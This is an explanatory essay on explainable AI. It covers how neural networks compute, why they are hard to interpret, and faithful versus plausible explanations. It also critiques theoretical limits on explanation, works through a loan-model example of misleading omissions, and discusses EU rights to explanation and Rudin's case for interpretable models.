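# Explaining Neural Networks to People Without Distorting Them

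## What a neural network learns and why it is hard to read

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its makers choose the form of the arithmetic, and a training procedure sets the numbers in it by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. The finished network often works very well, but often nobody, including its makers, can say how. The field of explainable AI tries to explain this. Its methods take a trained network and produce something a person can read, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered or a short set of rules. Any such explanation is simpler than the network it describes, and its reader usually has no independent way to tell whether it is right.

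### How the problem arose

Early AI programs were easier to read than neural networks. MYCIN, a research system from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, used rules written by people and could list the ones behind a particular diagnosis. Such programs were called expert systems. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* uses chess to show how machine learning differs. To build an expert system, an engineer writes down a grandmaster's knowledge of openings as rules. With machine learning, the engineer supplies a database of games and a learning procedure, and the computer works out which moves tend to go with which results. The engineer has almost no control over the individual numbers the computer learns, so the method can find solutions nobody would have thought to program, but nobody can simply look them up afterwards.

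By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained networks. This work became more urgent in the 2010s, when networks with many layers ("deep learning") spread through image recognition, game-playing and language processing, and the public began to worry about software that helped decide criminal sentences and credit. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded a programme called XAI, short for explainable AI, and the field now goes by that name. Current language models produce fluent explanations of their own answers on request, but these explanations are much harder to check than to get. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still treats checking them as an open problem.

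### From input to output

The basic part of a network is the neuron, or unit, which holds a single number called its activation. Neurons stand in layers. The activations in the first layer are the input itself: one number per pixel, say, or one per box on a form. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies the activations below it by weights, one weight per connection, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used this pair of formulas for a neuron $j$:

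$$x_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i \qquad\qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

Here the $y_i$ are the activations in the layer below, the $w_{ji}$ are the weights and $b_j$ is the bias. The curve maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives 0.5, a large positive total gives nearly 1, and a large negative total gives nearly 0. Without the curve, extra layers would achieve nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

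The last layer holds the output. The layers in between are called "hidden" because the training examples specify what goes in and what should come out, but not what these neurons should do. Training starts from small random weights. For each example, the procedure compares the actual output with the desired one, squares the difference, and calculates how the total error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes new activations for each input.

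A network's weights can hold much more than a list of its training examples. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on facts about who is whose aunt, father, wife and so on in two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right. Its input had a separate neuron for each person and no information about nationality or age. Yet one neuron in the next layer had learned to separate the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The network had learned these patterns in the facts because they help to predict who is related to whom.

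Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as compression. Anyone who has the equation of a pendulum and its starting position can regenerate a whole table of measurements, and a network generalises to new cases to the extent that it finds comparable shortcuts in its data. "Distilled representation" is a convenient name for what a network has condensed from its training data into its weights and activations. (It has nothing to do with "knowledge distillation", in which engineers train one model to imitate another.)

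### Seventeen numbers

The family-tree network was unusually easy to read because some of its neurons matched ideas that people already have. A smaller network from the same research is harder to read. It detects whether a row of six on/off values is symmetrical, meaning that the row reads the same from both ends. It has six input neurons, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, with seventeen weights and biases in all. The weights below come from cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, an online rerun of the experiment in which every input is +1 or −1. The trained network correctly classifies all 64 possible rows, eight of which are symmetrical.

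| Weights from input position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| into hidden neuron A | −1.90 | +3.79 | −7.55 | +7.55 | −3.79 | +1.90 |
| into hidden neuron B | +1.88 | −3.74 | +7.45 | −7.45 | +3.74 | −1.88 |

Both hidden neurons also have a bias of about −2.4. The output neuron has a positive bias and negative weights from A and B, so it comes on only when both of them are quiet. Here is the calculation for two rows that differ in the last position alone:

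| Input row | Weighted sum, A | Weighted sum, B | Activation, A | Activation, B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + − + + − + | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | near 1 (symmetrical) |
| + − + + − − | −3.80 | +3.76 | 0.002 | 0.79 | near 0 (not symmetrical) |

Even if this printout included every multiplication, it would leave out what most people want to know when they ask why. It shows that the network rejected the second row because neuron B reached 0.79, but not why B responds to that row or whether A or B will activate for every other lopsided row.

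Within each hidden neuron, positions that mirror each other have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs from any symmetrical row add up to zero. The three mirror pairs have weights in the ratio 1:2:4. No combination of 1, 2 and 4 adds or subtracts to zero, so any asymmetry leaves a remainder. Because A and B have nearly opposite weights, the remainder is positive in one of them, and that neuron switches the output off.

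Nobody put mirror pairs or powers of two into the training procedure. In a longer report from 1985, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that the solution surprised them and was more elegant than any they had considered. They also warned against expecting such solutions in general. When a network has more hidden neurons than its task requires, as is usual, "the hidden units are not readily interpreted", because the meaning lies in the pattern of activity over all of them rather than in any one.

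The task also doesn't determine which solution a network learns. Of the thirty random starting points that cybertronai tried, twenty led to a perfect network. Seventeen of those networks had the 1 : 2 : 4 pattern, and three had a different arrangement that also works. In the book version of the 1985 report, *Learning Internal Representations*, networks learned to tell a block letter T from a block letter C in any position or rotation. One run produced a detector for the protruding stem of the T, and others produced detectors for vertical or diagonal bars. Another network relied on compactness, with a C switching off 20 of its hidden neurons and a T switching off 21. Someone who knew only the task and the correct answers could not have guessed which method a given network was using.

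### Secret, too large, or foreign

People call a model opaque, or a black box, in at least three situations, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes a model is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. A bank's credit formula might have only ten weights and be clear to the bank's staff, while the applicant has no access to it. Disclosing the formula solves this without any explanation method. The example also shows that opacity depends on who is looking. Zednik adopts a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is always opaque *to* someone, a person who does not know the elements that matter for explaining it.

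Disclosure helps much less when the model is too large to follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) gives the usual test, "simulatability", which a model passes if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, passes if it is shallow. A tree with ten thousand branches fails, even though each question is still readable. For this reason, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) treats transparency of the entire model, of its components and of the training algorithm as separate matters. A deep network lacks even the last of these, because nobody can guarantee in advance that its training algorithm will work on a new problem, although the algorithm itself fits on a page of algebra.

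Even a small, public model may remain unreadable, because its internal patterns match no concept that people have. The best evidence comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. Several of them learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers fully understand the one with ten weights, which handles lists of two. They used its weights to derive an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured. They more or less understand one with 32 weights. They do not yet understand the next one they studied closely, which has 432 weights, takes lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time.

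The network is hard to understand even though it is small and does a job that any schoolchild could do. Its 432 numbers would fit on a sheet of paper, and someone with a calculator could work out an answer in a day, with fewer than 3,000 multiplications. ARC deciphered five of the sixteen hidden neurons. One of them, for instance, holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. But most of the other eleven have too many interlocking connections to be deciphered the same way. Readers discussing *AlgZoo* online have since made some progress. One of them sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", but admitted that the account was long and involved a fair amount of hand-waving. ARC's standard is high, since it wants an explanation good enough to yield the network's accuracy without running it on examples. By a looser standard, the network is partly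 understood.

A commercial language model is typically opaque in all three ways, and publishing its weights removes only the secrecy. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, grant that a full dump of weights and activations is in a sense an explanation from the inside, but one that is neither understandable nor efficient enough to use except on trivial problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researcher to a physicist who can see and move every particle. Such a physicist still could not predict the weather. Researchers need a way to translate the numbers into concepts, and single neurons are poor units for this because many respond to several unrelated things. Nobody knows whether a translation always exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and they concede that their branch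 of the field has no prospects if this is false.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction.

The symmetry network shows the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. It would be false to say that the network has memorised the eight symmetrical rows and checks each input against the list, because its weights contain no such list. Yet this explanation sounds sensible and predicts the right verdict on all 64 rows. A faithful explanation is that the network multiplies the six values by −1.90, +3.79, −7.55 and so on, does the same again with the signs reversed, and accepts the row if neither total rises much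 above zero. Few people would find this persuasive or even interesting.

Both answers predict the same output for every possible input, so testing the network on more rows cannot decide between them, but changing its internal activity can. The weights imply that holding neuron B at zero would make the network start accepting 28 of the 56 lopsided rows, which the memorised list gives no reason to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's.

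Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be worse than an obviously bad one, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Asking people to rate explanations does not help identify the faithful ones, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model.

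Even if an explanation helps users make better decisions, that is little evidence that it describes how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives a similar warning about current language models, whose explanations can be fluent and coherent but still miss the computations that influenced the answer. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, whose results can differ across tasks and models.

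Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn", since every explanation approximates the model and so loses something. They consider searching for individual counterexamples unproductive and would rather measure how faithful a method is. Such a measure could show, for example, that a method is faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others.

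## Why an explanation leaves things out and when that misleads

Each method of explaining a neural network brings out some of what the network does and hides the rest, like a colored filter over a page of notes in red and blue ink. Through a red filter, the white paper looks red, so the red notes disappear into it, while the blue notes look almost black because they reflect hardly any red light. A blue filter does the opposite. The marks seen through either filter are real, but someone with only the red filter would miss the red notes.

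Unlike a filter, which only removes light, an explanation method can add patterns of its own. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, warn that an explanation may reflect artefacts of the method instead of how the network works. A second filter would soon reveal the missing notes on the page, but a second explanation method is a weaker check because several methods can agree and all be wrong.

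The reader of the page can also remove the filter, which nobody can do with a large network. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 4 billion bits of text in a year. A fairly small language model, with 7 billion weights stored at four bits each, takes up 28 billion bits, so reading it once would take seven years. The reader would then have to remember it, and the record for memorising π is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

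### How much an explanation has to lose

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes explanation as lossy compression, which permanently discards detail, as when a photograph is saved as a smaller file. Research has repeatedly found that explanations with too much information overwhelm people and defeat their purpose. Sarkar argues that if models grow and explanations cannot, each explanation must discard a larger share of the model and will be further from the computation behind the prediction. Pictures can convey more than text, but using them only postpones the problem.

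Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some decisions of very advanced systems will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. One of his examples is a mortgage system that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred, with the network's weights, would help nobody, so the system reports only the one or two most important. But the other facts also contributed, and the reported ones alone might have led to a different decision. He supports his claim with a counting argument. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ binary digits but only $2^N-1$ shorter strings, so no scheme can shorten every string and still allow exact recovery.

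The counting argument shows that some strings cannot be compressed, but not that a trained network is one of them. Training works because the data contain patterns, and patterns make compression possible. For the symmetry network, the sentence "accept the row if it reads the same from both ends" correctly predicts every output, but it doesn't describe how the network computes them.

For the same reason, the number of weights is a poor guide to how much an explanation must leave out. Sarkar himself mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that would perform as well if trained alone. If that is right, many of the large network's weights may hold nothing an explanation needs to keep.

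### What Rao's theorem proves

A better measure of how much there is to explain is the length of the shortest program that does what the network does. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a theory of explanation on this measure, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity. If $f$ is the model, treated as a function from inputs to outputs, its complexity is

$$K(f) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p,x)=f(x)\ \text{for every input } x\,\}$$

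where $p$ is a program, $|p|$ is its length in bits and $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer. Switching to another computer or programming language changes the complexity of any function by at most a fixed constant. The file of weights, together with the code that runs it, sets an upper limit on $K(f)$. The true value may be far lower, and no general procedure can compute it.

In Rao's theory, an explanation is another function $g$ that takes the same inputs as $f$ and approximates its outputs. A reader can cope with explanations of complexity at most $k$. The error function gives the smallest error that any of these can achieve:

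$$\varepsilon_f(k)=\inf_{g:\,K(g)\le k}\ \mathcal{E}(f,g)$$

The error $\mathcal{E}$ can be the worst mismatch over all possible inputs or the average mismatch over inputs as they occur in practice. Increasing $k$ never increases $\varepsilon_f(k)$, because every explanation that was simple enough before remains simple enough.

Rao's central theorem is that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. The proof is short:

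1. Suppose that $K(g)<K(f)$, but that $g$ and $f$ agree on every input.
2. Then $g$ and $f$ are the same function, so the shortest program for $g$ also computes $f$.
3. That program has length $K(g)$, which is less than $K(f)$. But $K(f)$ is by definition the length of the shortest program that computes $f$, which is a contradiction.

(Rao's version requires $g$ to be simpler by at least some constant. With the computer fixed, the proof works without it.)

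This argument is sound, but it applies to any function, so its conclusion is weak. It shows only that the explanation and the model differ on at least one input, which could be an unrealistic one, such as a loan application from someone aged 400.

Rao does offer a result about larger errors, for a model whose yes-or-no answers are completely random. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are about a million cases, so listing the answers takes about a million bits. Rao is wrong to claim that any explanation even slightly shorter than the list will almost certainly be wrong in at least a quarter of the cases, since a program that stores 60% of the list and answers "yes" to everything else will be wrong in only about 20% of them. Rao's argument does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the list, but it has little bearing on trained networks, which are useful because their answers are not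 random.

The theorem also has a version for average error, which says that any explanation simpler than the model must have an average error above zero. This fails when some inputs never occur. Imagine a loan model that follows a one-line rule for every real applicant but takes its answers from a huge random table whenever the applicant's age is negative. The table makes the model far more complex than the rule, but the rule's average error is zero because nobody has a negative age. In such cases, Rao's proof replaces the model with one that behaves simply on the inputs that never occur. It then assumes that the original cannot be much more complex than the replacement, which is false here because the table accounts for nearly all the complexity.

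Program length is also a doubtful measure of how hard something is to understand, although Rao treats the two as matching. A telephone directory takes a long program to produce, but anyone can use it. The *AlgZoo* network with 432 weights is a short program, and ARC's researchers still do not understand it. Suzuki and Wang are more careful and assume only that an explanation must be short to be interpretable, not that every short explanation is interpretable.

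Rao's definition covers only explanations that could stand in for the whole model, with an output for every input. "The model never approves anyone under 18" is short and may be exactly true, but it falls outside the definition because it doesn't help anyone predict the decisions about adults. So the theorem rules out explanations that are both simpler than the model and complete, but not simple, true explanations that are incomplete.

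### A stronger claim from Suzuki and Wang

Suzuki and Wang try to prove a stronger claim, which would apply even to an explanation of how a model responds to a single input. They argue that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness. Giving up one can make the other three easy. A chatbot that always replies "I am an AI" has a short, completely faithful explanation, but it performs badly. A program that repeats the user's prompt also has such an explanation, but it performs perfectly only if repeating the prompt is the whole task.

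Leaving out some smaller terms, their inequality is

$$-\log Q(y\mid x) + L\,|e_x| \;\ge\; C(y\mid x)$$

Here $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the desired answer $y$ for input $x$. The explanation $e_x$ has $|e_x|$ characters of at most $L$ bits each, and $C(y\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. The inequality holds because anyone with a completely faithful explanation knows the probability of every possible answer, so they need only a short code to pick out a likely $y$. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces $y$. So if good answers are hard to produce and the model makes them likely, the explanation has to be long.

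The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer being explained, because a program can produce an answer by simply containing it, so $C(y\mid x)$ is never much larger than the answer itself. It requires almost nothing for a yes-or-no loan decision, and for a page-long answer from a chatbot it cannot require much more than a page, which people can read. It can require a longer explanation when the output is large, such as an image, or when the output includes the network's internal activations, which Suzuki and Wang allow. They acknowledge that the result covers only complete faithfulness. Their practical advice is to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, which makes sense however long an explanation the inequality requires.

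### Explaining less, and what regulators can require

An explanation can leave out less if it covers fewer inputs. A global explanation covers every input, while a local one covers only inputs close to a particular case. Rao shows that, for a given limit on complexity, the best local explanation never has a larger worst-case error than the best global one, because the global explanation also applies locally.

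A local explanation can also be much simpler if the model's output changes gradually. Suppose a credit score depends only on income and moves by at most 2 points for every £1,000. If an applicant scores 640, that number is right to within a point for everyone whose income is within £500 of theirs. Covering all cases this way quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, each divided into ten steps, there are ten billion small regions. Rao claims that a local explanation can stay short even for a large neighbourhood, but the proof for that case uses a program that returns the right number for each small region without storing those numbers anywhere, so the argument works only for small neighbourhoods.

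"Applicants almost identical to you score about 640" is simple and accurate, but it gives no reason for the score. A useful explanation has to cover changes large enough for the applicant to care about, and a simple account may no longer be accurate over that range.

Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error. If so, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, might contain a contradiction. But Rao's proof shows only that some error must remain when a model is too complex for people to grasp. Rao also claims that the error stops being negligible as models become more complex, which does not follow. This claim relies on a bound equal to the smallest possible gap between a correct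 output and an incorrect one, and that gap need not grow with the model's complexity. A regulator who demanded a simple explanation with no errors on any input could be asking for the impossible, but the theorem gives no reason to think this of a regulator who accepted mismatches in 1% of cases.

Rao more usefully proposes that a requirement should specify the explanation's purpose, the inputs that matter for that purpose, and how much error and complexity are acceptable. The choice of inputs can completely change the verdict on an explanation.

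### A rule that is 96% faithful

Suppose a bank's model has decided on 1,000 loan applications, and someone explains it by saying that it approves people who earn more than £30,000. This rule matches the model's decision for 960 applicants. The 40 mismatches are all among the 50 applicants who became self-employed in the past two years. The model refused all 50, but the rule predicts only ten of those refusals, because the other 40 applicants earn more than £30,000.

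| Applicants | Number | Rule matches model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently self-employed | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |

The overall figure is correct and would reassure most people, but for the recently self-employed the rule matches the model less than half the time. According to the rule, a refused applicant who earns £45,000 should have got the loan. An auditor checking whether the bank treats self-employed people differently would see a rule about income and conclude that it doesn't, even though the model refused all fifty recently self-employed applicants. A spot check might not reveal the problem, because an auditor who compared the rule with the model on 20 randomly chosen applicants would have a 44% chance of finding no mismatch.

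Rao's theorem does not explain these mismatches, because adding "and did not recently become self-employed" to the rule would make it match the model on all 1,000 applicants. The 40 mismatches are a problem largely because they are all people who recently became self-employed. If they had instead been scattered among people who earn within a few hundred pounds of the threshold, the rule would still be 96% faithful, and it would be a good approximation for most purposes.

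Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a real model with a similar fault, although it modelled pollution rather than explaining a network. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen spreads. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This unintentionally put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and later versions dropped the simplification. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, likewise argues that explanations can deceive without anyone intending it, through the limits of a method, readers' cognitive biases or an organisation's priorities.

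### Idealisation or rationalisation

The loan rule is a surrogate, a simple model that someone fits to a network and then reads in its place. Some critics think that surrogates mislead by their nature. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection and reconstructs it in three premises:

1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the network.
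2. It represents the network imperfectly, and sometimes gives different outputs.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Critics whom Fleisher quotes call the result "ersatz understanding". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, says such explanations must be wrong. Fleisher accepts the first two premises, pointing out that nobody would need the network if a surrogate matched it perfectly. He rejects the third because it would rule out much successful science.

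His main example is the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a gas to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another, which isn't true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation accounts for both and is more accurate, but someone who learns the simpler law still gains a real understanding of why gases behave as they do. Scientists call such a deliberate misrepresentation an idealisation. The gas law would not count as an explanation by Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy.

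Fleisher argues that surrogates can work in the same way, using a method called LIME as his test case. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, such as a loan application with a different salary or a photograph with some patches greyed out, and records the network's answer to each. It then fits a weighted sum to those answers, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. The weighted sum is simple enough to work out on paper. When LIME treats part of a photograph as having no influence, this is strictly false, but it indicates that the part makes no important difference, just as the gas law does with the forces between molecules.

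Idealisations can also leave out things that do make a difference, to isolate one pattern. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood, and biologists explain how this could evolve with a model in which bats return favours over many rounds. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would obscure the long-term benefit of sharing. LIME similarly ignores what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed drastically, because an applicant is more likely to be able to make small changes.

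The analogy with the gas law is weakest on the question of where an idealisation stops working, because physicists know where the gas law fails. Sullivan explains that they can add the interactions back as a series of extra terms and show that these contribute almost nothing at low pressure and high temperature. Someone explaining a neural network usually has no fuller account to compare with the surrogate. Fleisher replies that scientists are in much the same position with climate change or the evolution of bats, which they understand only through models, and that they judge those models by how well they predict and explain. He concedes that explanation methods often give conflicting results about which inputs mattered, and that successful uses may currently be rare.

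Fleisher has shown that a surrogate can provide understanding, but we need evidence to tell whether a particular one does. That evidence should be easier to get than in climate science, since anyone with access to a network can run it on any input as often as they like.

Sullivan also starts from the gas law but applies a stricter rule from the philosopher Michael Strevens, that an idealisation should distort only what makes no difference to the result. The map of the London Underground straightens the tunnels, which doesn't matter to someone changing trains but would seriously mislead someone digging a new tunnel. Sullivan finds that idealisation failure is common by this rule, affecting leading methods that score the importance of inputs and leading methods that look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. In one comparison she cites, even the best importance-scoring method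 agreed with the model only about 85% of the time.

The two views disagree about whether an explanation may leave out something that makes a difference. Fleisher allows it when the reader's interest lies elsewhere, so he could defend the loan rule as a way to focus on the pattern that matters to most applicants. The loan rule fails the stricter standard because self-employment decided 40 cases. But if "makes a difference" meant a difference to any possible input, nearly every short explanation of a large network would fail too. The standard works better if it counts only differences in the cases for which the reader will use the explanation. The loan rule could then be acceptable for an applicant with a permanent job but not for the auditor.

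### A test for misleading omissions

Sarkar distinguishes an incomplete model, which leaves something out, from an incorrect one, which represents that thing as absent. The loan rule is incomplete because it doesn't mention self-employment. The auditor takes the omission to mean that self-employment has no effect, and that belief is incorrect.

This suggests that an explanation misleads when it leaves out something that affects the network's output in cases where the reader will rely on the explanation, and nothing warns the reader of the omission.

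To apply it, an explainer first works out what the reader will do with the explanation and which cases that involves. As Schuster and Boge note, a researcher debugging a network will usually need more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction. The explainer then compares the explanation with the network on those cases and calculates their agreement, both overall and for each group that matters to the reader. If the explanation leaves out an input that the reader might care about, the explainer changes that input while keeping the others fixed and checks whether the output changes. For the bank, this means rerunning the applications of refused applicants who earn more than £30,000 as if they had been employees throughout.

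If the output does change, the explanation should either include the missing factor or briefly state where it stops applying. For example, "The model approves people who earn more than £30,000, but this rule does not cover the recently self-employed" does not explain how the model treats that group, but the auditor would know to ask.

The test is weakest when nobody thinks to check the right group or input, so it helps to list the cases where the explanation and the network disagree and look for what they have in common. In the loan example, all 40 mismatches would have had the same kind of entry under employment history.

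## Deciding what to explain, for whom, and whether to use a simpler model

People who ask for an explanation of a neural network may want to know why it made a particular decision, what would have changed that decision, how it behaves in general, or what happens inside it. A good answer to one question can be useless or misleading for another, so the first step is to decide which question to answer and for whom. The table sets out the questions and readers for the bank's loan model, which approves people who earn more than £30,000 unless they became self-employed in the past two years.

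| Question | Main readers | Kind of answer that serves | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this decision? | Professional using the system, person affected | The few factors that decided the case | "You recently became self-employed" |
| What would have changed it? | Person affected | Changes to the inputs that reverse the decision | "With the same income from a permanent job, you would have got the loan" |
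| How does the model behave in general? | Auditor, professional | Rules with their exceptions, and results for each group | "It refused all 50 recently self-employed applicants" |
| What happens inside it? | Developer | An account of the internal steps, detailed enough to test | Which neurons respond to self-employment, and what they affect |

The reason a model refused someone can differ from the change that would have reversed its decision. Of the 50 recently self-employed applicants, ten earned £30,000 or less. "Your income is too low" is a true reason for refusing any of those ten, but an applicant who reapplied after finding better-paid freelance work would be refused again. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would reverse the decision, would have to include both income and self-employment. Counterfactuals can also be unhelpful, because the smallest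 change that reverses a decision may be one that nobody can make, such as being five years older.

An auditor needs to know how the model treats a group, which applicants cannot learn from their own cases. A loan officer who can overrule the model needs the reasons for its decision in the case at hand, to compare with what the officer knows about the applicant, and a warning about the kinds of case the model gets wrong. A developer who wants to stop the model penalising self-employment has to find out whether the network relies only on the employment box or also infers self-employment from irregular monthly income, because deleting the box will change little if it does both.

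### What European law requires

In the EU, the person affected has a legal right to some of these answers. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

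In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation, because people cannot contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand. The explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A company cannot meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have led to a different result.

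The law therefore requires an explanation to be both accurate and understandable. CK received a score that was easy to understand but contradicted the real assessment. The formula would have been accurate, but most people could not have understood it. The conflict Rao says regulators face need not arise here, because an explanation of one decision does not have to reproduce the whole model.

Checking an explanation's accuracy may require much more material than the applicant can use. The Vienna court handling CK's case pointed out that companies could supply false information if nobody could verify it. Its expert wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. Under the ruling, a company that considers such material a trade secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must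 give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. So the applicant can receive a short explanation while someone with more time and expertise checks it against the system.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, creates a second right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. If such a decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* refers to decisions based "mainly" on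 a system's output, which allows for a human decision-maker. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right.

As of December 2026, it is unclear how much use anyone can make of Article 86. It began to apply on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, had postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers, but not Article 86 itself. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that they include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before that date, and so Article 86 does not yet cover any system.

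Even after that date, the Act will cover systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that doesn't significantly change its scoring system's design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe one under the GDPR.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation under Article 86 should let people recognise possible breaches of the law, such as biased data or missing human oversight. That is a lot to expect from an account of one decision, because a refused freelancer would need to know how the model treated the other 49.

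### Rudin's argument for readable models

Before choosing an explanation method, a developer should ask whether the task needs an opaque network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions rarely if ever need one, and that developers should instead build models that people can read. Such models have a restricted form, which may mean using only a few inputs, for example, or making a prediction that never falls as a certain input rises. The model serves as its own explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it.

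Rudin says that simple methods often perform about as well as deep networks on structured data, once someone has prepared the data properly. Structured data here means tables whose columns already stand for something meaningful, such as age or income. Rudin mainly disputes the belief that a more readable model must be less accurate. DARPA illustrated this belief in its announcement of the XAI programme with a graph of accuracy against explainability that had no units and no data behind it.

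Readable models also make it easier to improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from reading the models to find errors and false assumptions in the data, correcting them and training again. The most accurate models this process produced were simple.

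Her remaining objections are to keeping the opaque model and adding an explanation. Several of them draw on COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple surrogate model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS does not seem to combine its inputs as simply as ProPublica's surrogate did. The surrogate could therefore have shown an effect of race that is not in COMPAS.

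Her criticism applies to ProPublica's claim about how COMPAS works internally, but not to its better-known finding about how COMPAS behaves overall. ProPublica got that finding by counting outcomes, without using a surrogate. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants.

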